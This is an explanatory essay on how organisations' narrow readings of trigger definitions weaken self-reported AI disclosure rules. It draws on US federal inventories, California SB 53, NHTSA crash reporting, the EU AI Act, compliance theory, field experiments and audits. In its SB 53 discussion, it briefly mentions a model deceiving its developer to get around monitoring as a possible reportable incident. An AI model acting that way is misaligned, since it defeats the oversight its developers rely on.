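# How narrow readings of categories weaken self-reported AI disclosure rules

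## What AI disclosure rules ask for and who decides what counts

AI disclosure rules are laws, government policies and public commitments that require a public agency or company to report or publish information about its AI systems, models, or incidents involving them. The duty of US federal agencies to list their uses of AI dates from an executive order of December 2020. California and New York have since passed laws for developers of the largest models, and the European Union has its AI Act. Under most of these rules, the organisation that must report also decides whether its own system, model or incident fits the rule's categories.

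Self-classification, in which organizations decide for themselves whether they must report, is hard to avoid because regulators seldom know what software an agency recently bought or how a company trained a model. What gets reported therefore depends heavily on the trigger definition, the wording that determines whether a case must be reported. A narrow reading of that wording excludes cases that the words or the rule's stated purpose could reasonably cover. Such a reading may be legally sound, but it reduces the information available to outsiders.

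### Five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Who reports | To whom | What triggers the duty | Who classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI inventory | Public agencies | A central government office and the public | The agency develops, buys or uses AI | The agency |
| Model documentation | AI developers | The public | Release of a new or substantially changed model | The developer |
| Incident report | Manufacturers, operators, developers | A regulator or emergency office | An event that meets listed criteria | The company, once it learns of the event |
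| Compute-threshold notification | AI developers | A regulator or the public | Training compute above a fixed number | The developer, from its own training records |
| Dangerous-capability disclosure | AI developers | The public, sometimes a regulator | A model reaches a set level of ability | The developer, often against a level it chose |

A government AI inventory lists how public agencies use AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), requires federal agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services to submit their "use cases" every year and post a public version online. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the latest total at 3,611 use cases across 56 agencies. For each entry, the agency answers a multiple-choice question about whether the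 use is "high-impact". It must answer further questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed uses that it has itself classified as high-impact.

Developers use model cards and system cards to describe a model, how they tested it, and what it should and should not do. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes a version of this compulsory for "frontier" models. Developers must publish a transparency report, or a model card with the same contents, no later than the day they deploy the model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

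An incident report is a notice to an authority that something went wrong. The most detailed American example is a car-crash reporting rule from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies have five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, or an air bag went off, if an automated system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

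A compute threshold imposes duties on a developer once it has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is attractive because nobody has to judge how capable the model is, but the developer keeps the records needed to calculate the total.

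A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, at which a developer has promised or is required to take extra precautions and make extra disclosures. California leaves large developers to define these thresholds in their own published frameworks and to assess their own models against them, so the developer decides both what the threshold is and whether a model has reached it.

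### Why a disclosure may be missing

OMB requires an agency that uses no AI to email OMB and post a notice saying so. Without that notice, an outsider cannot tell whether an agency that lists no AI on its website uses none or has neglected to report it.

Staff may also not know the rule, or may have lost track of it. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that backs loans to small firms, published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirements had been taking shape since 2020. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office, SBA officials could not determine why earlier inventories had never appeared, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone had studied the definition and concluded that it excluded the agency's systems.

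Deliberate silence is a different problem, in which the reporter leaves out a system despite knowing that the rule covers it. OMB's guidance forbids agencies from withholding a public entry to conceal inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment.

In a narrow reading, the reporting organization knows the rule and has the system but concludes that the definition does not cover it. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says that agencies often reasoned this way in the latest federal inventories, treating a tool as not high-impact if it did not itself make the decision.

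A company reading a rule narrowly is different from a regulator or legislature changing the rule. NHTSA used to require a report of every crash involving an automated driving system, the kind that does all the driving at least some of the time. Since June 2025, according to *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), NHTSA's paperwork filing for its crash-reporting order, minor crashes count only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or did the striking. NHTSA also dropped the monthly report that companies filed when they had no crashes to report. A fall in reports after that date could come entirely from the new text, even if every company read its duties exactly as before. New York's legislature has also amended the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More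 Closely with California*, the amendment narrowed the group with the heaviest duties by replacing a compute test for "large frontier developer" with a revenue test.

In August 2026 the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, sent every department a memorandum titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In it, Kupor (2026) concludes that several common uses of AI, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact under OMB's rule. Kupor notes that OPM consulted OMB, but that the assessments are not OMB determinations and agencies must still decide for themselves. In practice, the memorandum may still work much like an amendment to the rule, because it went to every department from the agency in charge of hiring policy.

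OPM would also dispute the word "narrow". Its post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, which accompanied the memorandum, describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Agencies can also read a definition too broadly, so a fall in the number of high-impact entries might be a correction.

### Where narrowing enters a definition

A trigger definition usually has several parts, and a reporter can read each of them tightly.

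A disclosure rule applies only if the system first counts as "AI", or as a "model" of the right kind. The federal definition is in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that governs agencies' use of AI. It covers all machine learning, and no system is too simple to qualify, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Plenty of products mix the two, so an agency could avoid the definition by describing a fraud-scoring tool as a rules engine. The State of California's *California Government Code Section 11546.45.5* (2024), the basis of the state's own inventory, excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, among other things. Crash reporting for cars also depends on how a system is classified. Tow-aways and minor property damage trigger reports for automated driving systems but not for "Level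 2" driver assistance, where the human must stay attentive. NHTSA found that companies had filed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Since the errors ran both ways, confusion explains them at least as well as strategy does.

Disclosure rules also differ on how large a part a system must play in a decision. California's inventory covers systems that "assist or replace" human judgement, which plainly includes software that summarises job applications for a hiring manager. The federal high-impact test is harder to meet because the output must serve as "a principal basis" for the decision. OMB adds two clarifications that are in some tension: AI can be used in a decision process in a sensitive category without being a principal basis for any decision, but a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

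Kupor resolves the tension by asking what justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and decides on that record, the justification is the review, not the AI summary. The memorandum applies the same reasoning to tools that score and rank candidates. But it requires the agency to treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the record. The classification therefore depends on how carefully a hiring official reads a file, which nobody outside the office can observe. Anex-Ries objects that summaries and recommendations will heavily influence the outcome anyway, while the agency need not apply the safeguards.

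OMB tried to guard against this with a list of uses that are presumed high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise, including hiring, loans and fraud detection. An official who takes a listed use out of the category must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. However, the list's opening words limit it to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency that thinks its tool fails that test could conclude that the presumption never applied and that no written notice is required. Kupor does not take this view and tells agencies to document every such determination.

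Whether a rule applies can also depend on a system's effect. The federal memorandum refers to a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect", and California's inventory law to a system that "materially impacts natural persons", but neither sets a numerical threshold. Senate Bill 53 defines incidents more concretely, but narrowly. Unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a "critical safety incident" under the relevant clause only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer judges that first.

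Disclosure rules can also depend on what stage a system has reached. OMB wants pilots and even systems still in development in the inventory, but its questions about risk management apply only to fully deployed uses, and small, short pilots can be exempt from the safeguards. An agency can put off the risk management questions by continuing to call a system a pilot. Senate Bill 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report, although a large developer must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The EU's rules for general-purpose models likewise depend on "placing on the market", as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows.

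OMB exempts national security systems and basic or applied research, unless the research aims at an application for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. It also allows agencies to report twenty everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports. High-impact uses still need their own entry, but the agency itself decides which uses are high-impact. OMB's instruction to "err on the side of inclusion" helps only when officials feel unsure.

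When a disclosure rule has several tests, reading each one slightly more strictly can greatly reduce the number of systems reported. Suppose an agency has 100 systems, all of which a generous reader would report, and each must pass three tests before the duty to report applies. Assume that passing one test doesn't affect the chance of passing another. If the agency reads each test so that 80% of systems pass, it reports 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51. If it reads each so that 60% pass, it reports 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22. Under the stricter reading, a quarter fewer systems pass each test, but the agency reports less than half as many.

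These totals depend on the assumption that the tests are independent. If the same systems fail all three tests, the totals are 80 and 60. If each test removes different systems as far as possible, they are 40 and zero. Real tests probably overlap somewhat, because a trivial tool tends to fail on both role and effect, so simple multiplication may overstate the loss.

### What would identify a narrow reading

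To attribute a missing disclosure to a narrow reading, an investigator has to rule out the other causes, and each requires a different record. A contract, police report or court filing can establish that the system or event existed. Earlier filings can show that the reporter knew the rule. The text in force on the relevant date shows whether a legislature or regulator had already narrowed the rule. Deliberate silence is the hardest cause to exclude, because a reporter can invent an interpretation afterwards as an excuse. The best evidence against that is a written exclusion decision made before anyone asked. The EU will continue to collect a similar record, because providers must register systems in the AI Act's high-risk areas even when they assess those systems as not high-risk. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final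 green light* (2026) reports that it survived. A second reader with the same facts should also be able to defend a wider classification. Outsiders who have none of this evidence face null compliance, meaning they cannot call a missing disclosure a violation because they cannot tell whether the rule applied.

FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes an SBA pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had not listed the pilot in its inventory. Its inspector general believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact, but SBA managers said that it did not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. This documented disagreement is direct evidence that informed readers can apply the same definition to the same system and reach different conclusions.

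The managers' view of "high-impact" explains only part of the gap. The federal inventory covers pilots and uses at every level of impact, so that view cannot explain why the pilot was missing altogether. FedScoop connects the project with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with the software company Palantir in January 2026, after the December deadline for submissions to OMB but before the agency published its inventory in March. Bad timing, or the poor record-keeping that GAO found at the same agency, could explain the missing entry regardless of how the managers read the definition.

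## Why reporters read categories narrowly: theory and experiments

The SBA's managers had an obvious motive for deciding that their fraud pilot was not high-impact, because that label brings extra safeguards. But they may have read OMB's definition in good faith and disagreed with their inspector general. Scholars of law and organisations have explanations that fit either possibility, and a few experiments and classification exercises help show how much incentives and honest doubt each matter.

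### Creative compliance and the meaning of vague law

Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a law while avoiding its purpose. In *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, McBarnet (2006) asks whether businesses can still present this practice as clean after the prosecutions at Enron, the American energy company that hid debts through its accounting and collapsed in 2001. The title refers to companies' usual defence that they committed no crime, white-collar or otherwise, because they technically obeyed every rule.

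An organisation can avoid disclosure by reading a rule's categories narrowly or by changing its system until they no longer apply. For example, an agency whose software ranks job applicants could add an official who signs off each ranking. If the official reads the applications, the agency has improved its hiring without disclosing anything, which is arguably a decent result. But the official may just sign whatever ranking the software produces, in which case the agency has avoided disclosure by changing only its paperwork.

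Lauren Edelman, another sociologist of law, offers an explanation that does not assume deliberate evasion, beginning with a 1992 article on American civil rights law, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) extends the argument to the courts, where judges came to defer to "symbolic" compliance, meaning policies and offices that look compliant regardless of what they achieve. When a personnel department adopts a sensible-looking policy and other employers copy it, the policy eventually becomes what the law means in practice, so the organisations governed by the law help determine its meaning.

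Kupor's memorandum on federal hiring partly fits this pattern, because an official who follows it may never consider the disadvantages of disclosure.

These accounts predict different patterns. If creative compliance is the main cause, readings should be narrowest where disclosure would do the organisation most harm, and broader where it would do less. If Edelman is right, organisations should converge on the same reading, including those with little to lose from a broader one. A researcher could test this by comparing how agencies classify the same commercial product when some have much more to lose from disclosure than others. The two processes can also reinforce each other, since a reading that one organisation devises to avoid disclosure may become standard practice elsewhere.

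### Rules and standards

The wording of a definition affects how much room there is for either process. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 50 is a rule because drivers can know what it requires before they set out. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides what counts as excessive after someone has driven. Kaplow treats timing separately from detail, since both rules and standards can be short or very intricate. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, but a rule written in advance can cover cases it should exclude and miss others it should cover.

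The EU's AI Act contains both a standard and something close to a rule. It lists sensitive areas, such as employment and education, in which AI systems are high-risk by default. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) quotes the exception in Article 6(3), a standard that releases a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including "by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The same article says that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which is much closer to a rule.

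The exception also changes who assesses the risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), EU legislators and the Commission assessed risk in the abstract when they drew up the categories, but whoever applies the exception has to judge how likely a particular system is to cause significant harm. This is usually the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider also describes the system's intended purpose, which is the starting point for classification under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

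Kaplow's account of standards assumes that an adjudicator eventually decides what a standard requires. When providers classify their own systems, this may never happen. A provider's reading of "materially influencing" is final for its system unless someone challenges it, so a vague definition is a bigger problem where checks are rare. A precise rule can still lead to disputes about measurement instead of wording, as happens with numeric thresholds for training compute.

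### A simple model of the decision to withhold

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, ask when people who have done something harmful will admit it. In their basic model, anyone who confesses is sure to pay a sanction, r, while anyone who stays silent has a probability p of being inspected and paying a larger sanction, s. Someone who cares only about the expected sanction confesses when r is no more than p × s.

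Suppose the fine is 100,000 and inspectors visit one person in ten. An offender who stays silent then pays 10,000 on average, so a regulator that fines confessed offenders 10,000 can expect offenders to confess. The number of offences stays the same because the expected fine has not changed, but the regulator no longer has to inspect people who have confessed. If an inspection costs 1,000, the regulator saves an average of 100 per offender.

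Kaplow and Shavell also consider inspectors who make mistakes. If an inspector wrongly clears a guilty person with probability q₀, the expected penalty for silence falls to p × (1 − q₀) × s. A successful narrow reading has the same effect, because the checker finds the right system but accepts that it falls outside the category.

This gives a simple model for AI disclosure. Let C be what the organisation loses by disclosing, p the chance of a check, q the chance that the checker rejects the narrow reading, and F the penalty. The organisation does better by withholding when:

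C > p × q × F

The table uses invented figures, with C = 20,000 and F = 100,000.

| Chance of a check (p) | Chance the checker rejects the narrow reading (q) | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1,500 | Withhold |
| 5% | 90% | 4,500 | Withhold |
| 50% | 30% | 15,000 | Withhold |
| 50% | 90% | 45,000 | Disclose |

Checking ten times as often does not change the decision if checkers still accept 70% of narrow readings, and neither does a much clearer definition if checks stay rare. If q is below 20%, withholding is cheaper even if the regulator checks every organisation. A higher fine could in principle make up for this, but with the odds in the top row it would have to exceed 1.3 million.

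In practice, an organisation that loses the argument probably also has to disclose, so it pays C on top of F. That raises the expected cost of withholding from 1,500 to 1,800 in the top row and from 45,000 to 54,000 in the bottom row, but the cheaper choice stays the same in all four rows.

C is often much larger than the cost of filling in a form, because classification triggers other duties. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a study of German AI startups, cites a 2021 estimate, prepared for the European Commission, that complying with the AI Act would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product. Median funding for the startups in the study was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on risk class. With a 5% chance of a check and a 30% chance of losing the argument, the penalty would have to exceed €14 million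 before even the lower compliance cost was less than the expected penalty.

Kaplow and Shavell also extend their model to many kinds of harmful act, and find that the cheapest scheme inspects people most often when they report no harmful act. A regulator that reviews only the disclosures it receives never inspects people who disclose nothing.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats an organisation as a single decision-maker. In an agency or company, the employee who classifies a system may spend weeks on extra paperwork if it falls within the category, but will probably never pay the fine for classifying it wrongly. For that employee, C is large and F is close to zero, even if the organisation as a whole would do better to disclose.

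Concern for reputation can lead reporters to read a category either narrowly or broadly. Newspapers may treat a long list of high-risk systems as a scandal, which raises C. But a company that sells to hospitals or governments might want to look careful, and exposure of a dubious exclusion could hurt it more than any fine. Federal agencies also have reputations to protect, and for them F may be a critical audit or an awkward hearing.

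Reporters who act from habit make no calculation. The SBA officials who could not explain their missing inventories do not seem to have weighed any options. An organisation may also keep using last year's classification because nobody has asked for a new one.

People also need to be able to justify their decisions to themselves. *The Criminalization of Compliance*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that corporate compliance programmes modelled on criminal law can backfire, because employees who come to see a programme as illegitimate find it easier to excuse misconduct while still thinking of themselves as good people. A vague trigger definition would give them an especially easy excuse, since they can point to the text. If the article is right, tougher policing may raise p and F but also make people readier to rationalise, an effect the model leaves out.

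The most important omission is probably honest doubt. An employee who cannot tell whether a system is high-risk may have no thought of escaping a duty, and does not know q either. But doubt and incentives can work together. When both answers seem defensible, people may favor the less burdensome one without noticing why.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence that checks and incentives change reporting. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each year, plants there with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the regulator. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of a proper audit, which suggests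 that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 plants carried on as before, but late in the second year the researchers also had a sample of the auditors' readings at those plants repeated.

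Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in boiler smoke), but the repeat visits found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but only 19% were in that band in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A better choice of auditors cannot explain the change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

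In the model's terms, the repeat visits raised p. The numerical limit probably kept q high too, because nobody can plausibly argue that a reading of 200 is below a limit of 150. But the trial cannot show how much the visits contributed by themselves, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat visits together. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a plant could undermine higher fees with side payments.

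Writing down a false number is also different from reading a category narrowly. A less prominent result from the trial is closer to the problem with AI disclosure. Whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it made, where its wastewater went and how much it discharged. A plant that failed to submit an audit could in theory lose its water and electricity. Some plants still did not submit one, usually claiming that the requirement did not apply to them. The regulator itself had no definitive list of eligible plants when the researchers chose their sample.

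The new system had no clear effect on this. In the first year, 70% of plants under it submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year the figures were 70% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that didn't submit one had good reasons, such as having closed or changed their products, and the regulator had previously told some that they were exempt. But the repeat visits checked pollution readings, and nobody systematically checked claims of ineligibility. A similar programme for AI inventories might make the published entries much more accurate without adding the missing ones.

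### Whether people classify the same system alike

If careful people with nothing at stake often disagree about a category, a reporter could classify something narrowly without having a motive to do so. Studies of the EU's AI Act provide some evidence on this, though most measure something slightly different.

The early exercises used drafts of the Act and are now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) sorted a sample of real AI systems and classified 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The systems came mainly from industry, and the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* cautions that the 2023 analysis did not account for the later exception in Article 6(3). In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues found that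 the computer scientists on their team recognised some high-risk cases that the legal scholar missed, and vice versa. An organisation that leaves classification to one profession could therefore produce a narrow result by accident.

For its 2026 study, which used the final Act, the appliedAI Institute gathered 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and two people then reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, they judged that 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

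The institute counted companies and the Commission counted applications, which weakens that comparison. The startups had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and a company's uses were independent of one another, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. The institute's result could therefore fit within the Commission's range. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exception, so a company relying on that exception could report a lower class than the reviewers assigned.

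The difference between the models and the reviewers is better evidence about interpretation. The models' votes would have classified 197 startups (35%) as high-risk. The reviewers reduced this to 142, moving 49 startups all the way down to low-risk. The models' labels matched the final human labels in 89.6% of cases, but the reviewers had seen the models' answers first, which probably made agreement more likely. The institute did not publish a measure of agreement between the two reviewers.

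Classification was sometimes difficult because it depended on small details of a system's use. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk for a factory machine but high-risk for a wind turbine, which can count as critical infrastructure. A provider can make either classification look reasonable by describing its product vaguely.

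Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that follows the Act's logic and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, researchers observed 11 employees classifying their own AI projects. Many struggled with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component". Only half of those who answered a later survey said they felt confident classifying a system with the questionnaire alone.

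Another 67 employees then used the questionnaire unobserved, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether EU product law requires an outside assessment of their system. Answering it can require knowing the details of 20 separate laws. Employees rated the availability of an expert very highly, but only 9% clicked to see an expert's contact details.

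Some of the mistakes made the categories broader. When Schnitzer and colleagues asked about prohibited uses of AI, several employees thought about how someone might misuse their system, although the question concerned its intended use. Confusion of this sort should produce errors in both directions, so if an organisation places nearly all its doubtful cases outside the category, confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, Schnitzer and colleagues did not ask several people to classify the same system, so their study cannot show how much ordinary disagreement to expect.

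Other researchers have measured agreement directly on related tasks, using statistics such as kappa and alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements into categories and reached a kappa of 0.69. They agreed more about requirements for documents (0.73) than about those for AI-specific risks (0.61), which called for more judgement. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts judged whether extracts from technical documentation complied with the Act, with three experts reading each extract. Their alpha was 0.651, even after training. It rose to 0.786 when the researchers left out certain annotators, so much of the disagreement came from particular people.

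Agreement about AI incidents also depends on what people are asked to classify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) checked the coding of 150 incidents involving children and found acceptable agreement about the type of harm but only moderate agreement about how the AI had failed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted service failures into four technical causes and reported much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 31. Before the sorting began, two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules.

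The engineers had an easier task than someone deciding whether a system "materially influences" a decision, and their sample was small. Still, the comparison suggests that shared rules, tested on real cases, can remove much honest disagreement. A single surprising exclusion is weak evidence of a motive when knowledgeable people agree only moderately, but it deserves more suspicion when a tested rulebook exists and outsiders nearly always reach the same answer.

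### When a narrow category is the better choice

Regulators sometimes have good reason to want fewer reports. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that the cost of processing reports counts against self-reporting. The more serious worry is that regulators will miss important reports among the trivial ones.

Banking is a familiar example. Banks must report transactions that they suspect involve criminal money, but a regulator may judge what counted as "suspicious" years later, with hindsight. Under the decision model, this can lead banks to report too much. Suppose a report costs a bank 200 and the fine for missing a case is 1 million. For a fairly ordinary transaction, the bank expects a 5% chance of a check and, if checked, a 1% chance of being faulted for not reporting. Not reporting would then cost 500 on average, so the bank reports the transaction and thousands of others like it.

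A broad definition can leave investigators worse informed. Under a narrow definition, an office with time to read 1,000 reports might receive exactly that many, 100 of them serious, and find all 100. A broad definition might bring in 20,000 reports, including 150 serious ones. If the office read 1,000 of these at random, it could expect to find seven or eight serious ones. To find 100 again, it would need a way to select 1,000 reports that included two-thirds of the serious ones.

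The argument is therefore strongest where sending a needless report has almost no downside for the sender, missing a report could be ruinous, and an official has to read every report with little help in sorting them. Some kinds of AI incident reporting could come to meet these conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. A rule that covered every potential harm and carried heavy fines might well lead to a very large number of reports.

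For now, though, missing reports seem to be the bigger problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that news-based incident databases can count the same event more than once. But it concludes that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

The flooding argument is even weaker for government inventories. The latest federal total is 3,611 uses, or about 64 per agency, and nobody has to investigate each one. Readers can search a public list for what interests them, and OMB already lets agencies report common uses, such as drafting documents, as a group.

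A real danger of flooding the regulator with reports justifies narrowing the definition, but it doesn't justify a company privately reading the existing one narrowly. NHTSA published its new damage threshold for minor crashes, so anyone comparing crash figures before and after the change can allow for it. A company that quietly applied its own threshold would also reduce the number of reports the regulator has to read, but nobody outside the company would know which crashes were missing.

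## Official audits of government AI inventories

In the decision model, the inspector is whoever might catch a missing disclosure. For government inventories, official auditors come closest to that role, because they can question staff and read records that agencies never publish. They can test an inventory in three ways. The quickest is to check each entry against the official form for blanks, duplicates and answers that the form did not allow. Auditors can also ask officials how they compiled the list and why they answered as they did. Finally, they can take a system they know about from another source, such as a contract or a news story, and check whether the agency listed it.

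Only this last test is designed to find missing systems, but it is slow and usually produces a few examples rather than an omission rate. An auditor would need a full list of an agency's systems to estimate what share the agency left out, and the inventory was supposed to be that list.

### Errors in the entries that agencies filed

In December 2023 GAO published a review of AI inventories at 23 civilian agencies. GAO mainly checked entries against the official instructions and questioned officials. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 uses of AI, almost half of them only planned and about 200 in operation. Five of the 20 supplied everything the instructions asked for, and the other 15 had several kinds of gaps or errors. The review is now dated because it covers fiscal year 2022 and OMB has since replaced the instructions.

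| Problem | Agencies | Scale | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required details missing | 13 | 346 uses had no stage of development | None |
| Stage of development not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 uses | None |
| Research projects that the instructions excluded | 9 | 277 uses | Too high |
| Systems that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 uses at the State Department, plus some at Homeland Security | Too high |
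| Duplicates | 4 | Eight uses shared names and summaries, for example | Too high |

None of these problems made the total too low, and the research projects alone account for 22% of it. But a check of filed entries can find only entries that should not be there, not systems that were left out, so these results don't show that agencies read the instructions too broadly. An agency that left out half its systems and described the rest perfectly would have been counted among the five with comprehensive inventories.

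The agencies gave GAO fairly ordinary explanations. The US Agency for International Development said its staff had included research projects by mistake. The State Department said it had included some because it expected them to be put into use. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the permitted answers fit and the form had no "other" option. Some agencies had interpreted the instructions differently. Most of these problems are missing or untidy data, which an agency could fix without changing what it counts as AI.

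Missing data can still reduce what the public sees. Agencies cleared 888 of the 1,241 uses for release. GAO classified the other 353 as sensitive or undisclosed, including any for which the agency did not answer the question about release. Some of these may therefore be undisclosed because an agency left a field blank, rather than because it decided to withhold them.

The State Department first classified 15 systems in its inventory as AI and then decided that they were not. GAO treated the original classification as the mistake, which may well be right. But the figures would look the same if the department had adopted a narrow reading after it filed. To tell which happened, a reader would need to know what the systems did and which definition of AI the department applied, since the federal government was using several at the time.

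GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, and in August 2024 it still listed all of the recommendations as open. Several agencies had a reasonable excuse, since they were waiting for new instructions from OMB. The departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had submitted their 2023 inventories as evidence of progress, but GAO found gaps in both.

### Agencies without a working list

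The remaining three agencies in the 2023 review reported no uses of AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt from the requirement. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the SBA told GAO that they had no inventory. Given its poor records, the SBA may not have checked whether it used AI.

An earlier study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho's *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), found a much larger gap. The researchers searched public sources on up to 220 federal agencies in October and November 2022 and found that roughly half or more had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The estimate is imprecise partly because the executive order was unclear about which agencies and sub-agencies it covered, so the researchers also looked at narrower groups. They would have missed any inventory that an agency sent to OMB but did not post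 publicly.

This is null compliance on a large scale. Lawrence and colleagues recommended that future mandates state which agencies must comply, which applications count as AI and how to interpret a failure to respond. They mostly blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, which vague mandates made worse. If they are right, most of the missing inventories belong under "no process". An agency that never assigned anyone to make a list may never have read the definition, so its missing inventory is not evidence of a narrow reading.

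Later instructions improved compliance. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 55 agencies had published either a plan for complying with OMB's AI policy or a written determination about their use of AI. Of the 24 largest agencies, 19 posted a plan by the deadline and the other five did so within several weeks.

A compliance plan does not guarantee a full inventory. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found nearly half of agencies' compliance plans for OMB's 2024 policy did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive.

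Agencies may also not know which AI systems their employees use. In 2021 GAO reported that 20 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition, and that most of them did not track their employees' use of systems belonging to states, cities or companies. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking this use, and ten had done so by November 2023. An agency that doesn't track it will leave those systems out of its inventory, however broadly it defines AI.

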